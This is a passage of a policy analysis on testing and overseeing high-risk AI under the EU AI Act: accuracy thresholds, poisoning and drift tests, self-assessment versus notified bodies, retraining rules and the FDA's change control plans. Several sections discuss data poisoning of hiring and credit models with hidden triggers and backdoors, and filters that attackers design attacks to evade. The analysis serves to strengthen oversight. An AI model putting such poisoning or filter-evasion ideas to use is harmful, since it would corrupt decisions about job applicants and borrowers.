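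The mark for groups is the weakest part of the plan. It lets accuracy in one group fall by five points, only because 400 cases can't reliably reveal a much smaller fall. Even so, a system that is right 92% of the time in every group has a 5% chance of failing in each, so with four groups it would fail in at least one about 19% of the time. An employer with enough staff should test more people in each group and raise the mark.

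Poisoning that only lowers overall accuracy falls under the same two-point limit as drift, because an employee wrongly left off the shortlist is harmed equally whatever the cause. If both could occur in the same year, their combined effect would have to stay within two points.

### When providers tune to the test

Once a test and its pass mark are public, providers will build systems to pass it, and they can do so without cheating. In the plan above, a system whose true accuracy is 90% has a 5% chance of passing the shift test. If the provider tries 20 versions with that accuracy, each on a new sample of cases, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same 2,000 cases does not solve this, because the provider then learns which changes improve results on those cases.

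A standard could require providers to report every attempt and raise the pass mark as the number of attempts increases. To keep the overall risk at 5% over 20 attempts, each version would have to score about 91.9% instead of 91.1%. A system with a true accuracy of 92% would then pass a single attempt only a little more than half the time, so allowing only a few attempts is better.

Hidden test data are a stronger remedy. For software-only biometric products, FIDO gives the laboratory exclusive access to the product during the test and forbids it to share the test images with the vendor. But outsiders can't check hidden data for wrong labels or missing groups. Repeated scores also give the provider information about the data, even if it never sees the data directly.

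In a poisoning test, the tester can publish the data but keep the details of the attack secret. The standard could state the attacker's budget, the attacker's aim and the pass mark. The tester would then choose the trigger, the target and the false records after the provider has finalised its training procedure and filters. The provider could prepare for the kind of attack but not for the particular records. It would also be harder to pass with a filter that recognises only last year's trigger.

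Tests also need to be updated as attacks improve. FIDO added deepfake videos to its tests in 2023, and Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. But scores from a new test can't be compared directly with older ones, since a lower score may only mean that the test is harder. The body that runs the test can keep a few reference systems and test them on both versions to measure the difference in difficulty.

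Drift tests can more easily use cases the model hasn't seen, because next year's cases don't exist when the provider trains it. A provider could fix the model, the metric and the pass mark in advance, then repeat the test each year on new cases.

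## Who checks the results, before release and afterwards?

For most high-risk systems, the provider both sets the pass mark and decides whether its system has reached it. Before putting a system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who carries out the assessment.

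| System | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider follows harmonised standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider follows only part of them | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

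If the robustness standard is still missing in December 2027, providers of biometric systems will probably have to use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Credit-scoring providers assess their own systems with or without standards.

Self-assessment is mostly a review of documents, and nobody other than the provider has to read the results or repeat a test. Under Annex VI, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring match the documentation.

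Under Annex VII, a notified body can demand further tests, and must run its own if the provider's do not satisfy it. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training and test data, and as a last resort to the model itself. Independent poisoning tests depend on this access. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended two more parts of Annex VII to regulated products, so notified bodies will also audit the manufacturers of these products periodically and may run extra tests during an audit.

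### The evidence on file

Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must include the testing procedures, the test data and their main characteristics, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also describe where the training data came from, the system's cybersecurity measures, and any changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance. The dates on the test reports can show whether the provider set its threshold before it saw the result, as Article 9(8) requires.

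The provider must keep the file for ten years and hand it over if a national authority makes a reasoned request. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products already on sale, can also get access to the training and test data. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, could previously request the file from the provider under the Act. Under the Omnibus, they request it through the market surveillance authority. They can also ask that authority to organise a test if the documents are not enough to settle the matter.

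Customers and applicants have no right to see the technical documentation. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system gets the figures in the instructions for use, but not the signed test reports supporting them, unless its contract requires the provider to share them.

### Monitoring, repairs and reports

After release, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin. The legislators wanted to let providers adapt monitoring to their own organisation. This flexibility is reasonable for the choice of detector, but a binding template could at least have required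 every provider to state and explain an alarm level.

The start date of the monitoring duty is also unclear. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements but not Articles 72 and 73, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats both articles as having applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so it is hard to see which systems the two articles could cover yet.

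Deployers have to supply much of the data. Article 26 requires them to monitor the system as the instructions describe, pass relevant information to the provider, and stop using the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Banks meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. Other deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is too short for many drift checks. An employer may need a year to find out whether the people its recruitment tool recommended were good at the job, and by then it may have deleted the tool's predictions. The provider should ask for longer storage in its contract, within the limits of data protection law.

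If a provider has reason to consider that its system no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to immediately repair, disable, withdraw or recall the system. If the provider declared a minimum accuracy of 90%, a monitoring result clearly below that after release gives it such a reason. Providers therefore have an incentive to measure accuracy rarely, or on few cases, because they will then seldom have clear evidence that they need to act.

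Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or within ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act counts an incident as serious if the system "directly or indirectly" led to a death, such a disruption, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) repeats this definition in its draft guidance from September 2025.

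Drift can do a lot of damage without meeting this definition. If a credit-scoring model wrongly refuses 200 more people a year than it used to, the provider doesn't have to report it unless the refusals break such a law, for example by discriminating. A provider that finds a hundred poisoned records before they harm anyone doesn't have to report them either, so authorities may learn little about attempted attacks. EU medical-device law handles gradual decline better. Unlike the AI Act, it requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents, even if no single incident would need a report.

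A provider that breaks its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extended this rule to slightly larger "small mid-caps". A group with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €300,000. The Omnibus also allows fines against suppliers that break the cooperation duties in Article 25, which gives a recruitment company some leverage over the vendor of its language model.

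### When retraining needs a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Drift alone does not qualify, because no one has changed the model. Retraining the model to correct the drift might be a substantial modification, so the definition can discourage providers from making the repair that Article 20 requires.

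CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) uses the example of a retailer's hiring tool to try to locate the boundary between substantial changes and maintenance. If the retailer starts using the tool for promotions and adds video analysis, the change is likely to be substantial. If it only retrains the tool on the last 12 months of applications, the change is closer to maintenance, but accuracy may still shift between demographic groups. Lowering the shortlist cut-off can also change the risks, even though the model and its data stay the same. CERRE is a think tank, and members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series.

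A retailer that substantially modifies the tool becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing.

Changes planned in advance do not need a new assessment. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a continuously learning system if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A model retrained every quarter may not count as one that "continues to learn", but its provider can rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the definition of substantial modification. A provider could abuse this by writing a plan broad enough to cover any change. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the initial assessment, and argues that later changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.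 It suggests that the Commission's forthcoming guidelines could include performance thresholds where feasible.

Even a good plan covers only one system. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one program to score patients' risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The alarm program adjusts its thresholds to the risk score. A planned update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm program now receives scores it was not validated on and may perform worse. Neither program has undergone a substantial modification. Only someone who monitors the two together, probably the hospital, is likely to notice any decline.

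### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before sale, has a more developed version of this idea, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA (2024) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their expected effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The current version of this guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

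Suppose a plan lets the maker of a pneumonia detector retrain it every quarter on new X-rays from the same types of scanner. To use invented numbers, the plan might allow release only if tests show with 95% confidence that the new version catches more than 90% of pneumonia cases, and if it wrongly flags fewer than 15% of healthy patients. In a test on 500 X-rays with pneumonia, the new version would have to catch at least 462. If its true catch rate were 93%, it would have only about a three in four chance of passing, so the maker would want a larger test or a better model. The plan would not cover a version that missed these limits or one trained on X-rays from a new type of scanner.

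A provider could write the same plan under the AI Act. The main difference is that the FDA examines the range before the manufacturer can use it, whereas the provider of a hiring or credit-scoring system approves its own.

### Frequent retraining, frequent tests

Retraining can counter drift, as it did in the longer LendingClub study, but every new version is untested. Fully testing the promotion system from the illustrative test plan after each retraining would include an accuracy test on 2,000 cases. The panel of reviewers spends 15 minutes on each case, which adds up to 500 hours.

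| Retraining | Reviewers' time per year | Chance that a system with steady 92% accuracy fails at least once | Attacker's yearly chance of success, if 5% per retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 500 hours | 7% | 5% |
| Quarterly | 2,000 hours | 25% | 19% |
| Monthly | 6,000 hours | 58% | 46% |

The last two columns assume that the results are independent and that the attacker tries every time. Monthly retraining would take 12 times as much of the reviewers' time, and a system that passes the poisoning test could still give a persistent manager almost an even chance of success within a year.

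The provider can avoid much of this work by running a regression test of the old and new versions on recent cases. If both versions shortlist an employee, they are both right or both wrong, so the reviewers need to judge only the cases on which the versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 5% of cases, about 1,000 cases are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point drop. The reviewers then judge about 50 cases, which takes 12 or 13 hours instead of 500. The comparison does not show whether either version is good enough, so the provider still needs to run the full test once a year.

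Poisoning tests need repeating less often than accuracy tests because they measure the training procedure more than any particular model. Earlier results remain informative if the procedure, filters, data sources and amount of data stay the same, but not if the provider switches from 40,000 records to the latest 2,000. EU product guidance supports this selective retesting. CERRE explains that a manufacturer that has to reassess a modified product need not repeat tests on aspects the modification does not affect. A planned-change document could therefore state which changes require a quick comparison and which require the full set of tests.

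### Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover poisoning?

A system that complies with the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but only if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A declaration that does not cover poisoning should therefore not qualify.

The overlap will help more with controlling access than with checking the model. The Cyber Resilience Act requires protection against unauthorised access, which makes it harder for an outsider to alter training records but does not stop an authorised broker from submitting false ones. The essential requirements contain no poisoning test, although under a recital, manufacturers should consider poisoning in their risk assessment. The first supporting standard, described in the European Commission's *First European standard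 published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, appeared on 18 November 2026 and sets generic principles for many kinds of product. More than 30 standards are in preparation.

A provider should therefore treat compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act as evidence about its access controls and still run the poisoning tests. Many high-risk systems cannot rely on such compliance, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and does not apply to a model that a bank builds for its own use and never sells.

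### Who could run independent tests?

Notified bodies have the clearest legal role, but they were not ready in 2026, partly because member states were slow to set up the national authorities that approve them. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, some member states had not formally designated their authorities. BSI, a certification company, describes itself as accredited to assess biometric AI under the Act. Accreditation confirms that a body is competent, but a member state must still designate the body and notify the Commission.

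The Omnibus lets existing notified bodies for regulated products, such as medical devices, assess AI under certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, this interim power lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the product duties begin, but the article itself sets only the deadline for applying. The Omnibus also introduced codes for the kinds of AI a body may assess, such as systems that process images or structured data, but a code for structured data doesn't show that a laboratory can design a good poisoning attack on a credit-scoring model.

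The EU also co-funds testing and experimentation facilities, where companies can try out AI in realistic conditions. These cover health care, manufacturing, farming and smart cities, so they could help a maker of diagnostic software but are little use to a provider of hiring or credit-scoring systems. National metrology institutes, which maintain a country's measurement standards, are good candidates for keeping hidden test data and reference systems. One of them, France's LNE, already evaluates AI systems. But neither the facilities nor the institutes can issue the certificates that Article 43 requires unless a member state designates them as notified bodies. They also have no finished European standard for poisoning tests.

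The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 July 2026, may add some capacity for testing. The Commission plans to strengthen Europe's ability to evaluate AI models before they reach the market, and to set up a secure platform where organisations in sectors such as health and finance can test AI. A hospital or bank might use the platform to check a system it has bought. However, the announcement concerns advanced AI and cybersecurity in general. It includes no opening date for the platform, no role for it in conformity assessment, and no commitment to test for poisoning or drift.

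### Should providers assess themselves?

The shortage of qualified testers is the best argument for self-assessment. If every hiring and credit-scoring system needed a certificate in December 2027, many would have to wait, and providers might put off useful retraining to avoid waiting again. The provider also has the data, the training code and the knowledge of how the system works. An outside assessor who only reads the provider's reports adds cost but little evidence. Authorities can still demand the file from a provider that assessed itself and impose fines later.

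However, the results of poisoning tests depend heavily on the tester's choices. Filters that had stopped every existing attack failed once Koh and colleagues designed attacks to evade them, and a provider has little reason to look that hard for a weakness in its own product. Drift tests also let a provider choose a favourable metric or period. The weak performance of the Epic sepsis model became widely known only after outside researchers tested it on their own patients. Applicants wrongly rejected by a hiring tool will rarely have enough information to complain, so the authorities may never have a reason to examine the provider's file.

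The case against self-assessment is stronger for poisoning than for drift, because outcomes eventually expose a model that has drifted, while a backdoor can stay hidden until someone uses it. But compulsory certificates would be premature while there are so few testers and no finished standard. Scarce expertise would be better used if outsiders designed the attacks, providers ran them, and authorities repeated the tests on a random sample of systems. If the repeated tests often contradict the providers' results, the Commission can use Article 43(6) to extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses without new legislation by Parliament and Council, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.
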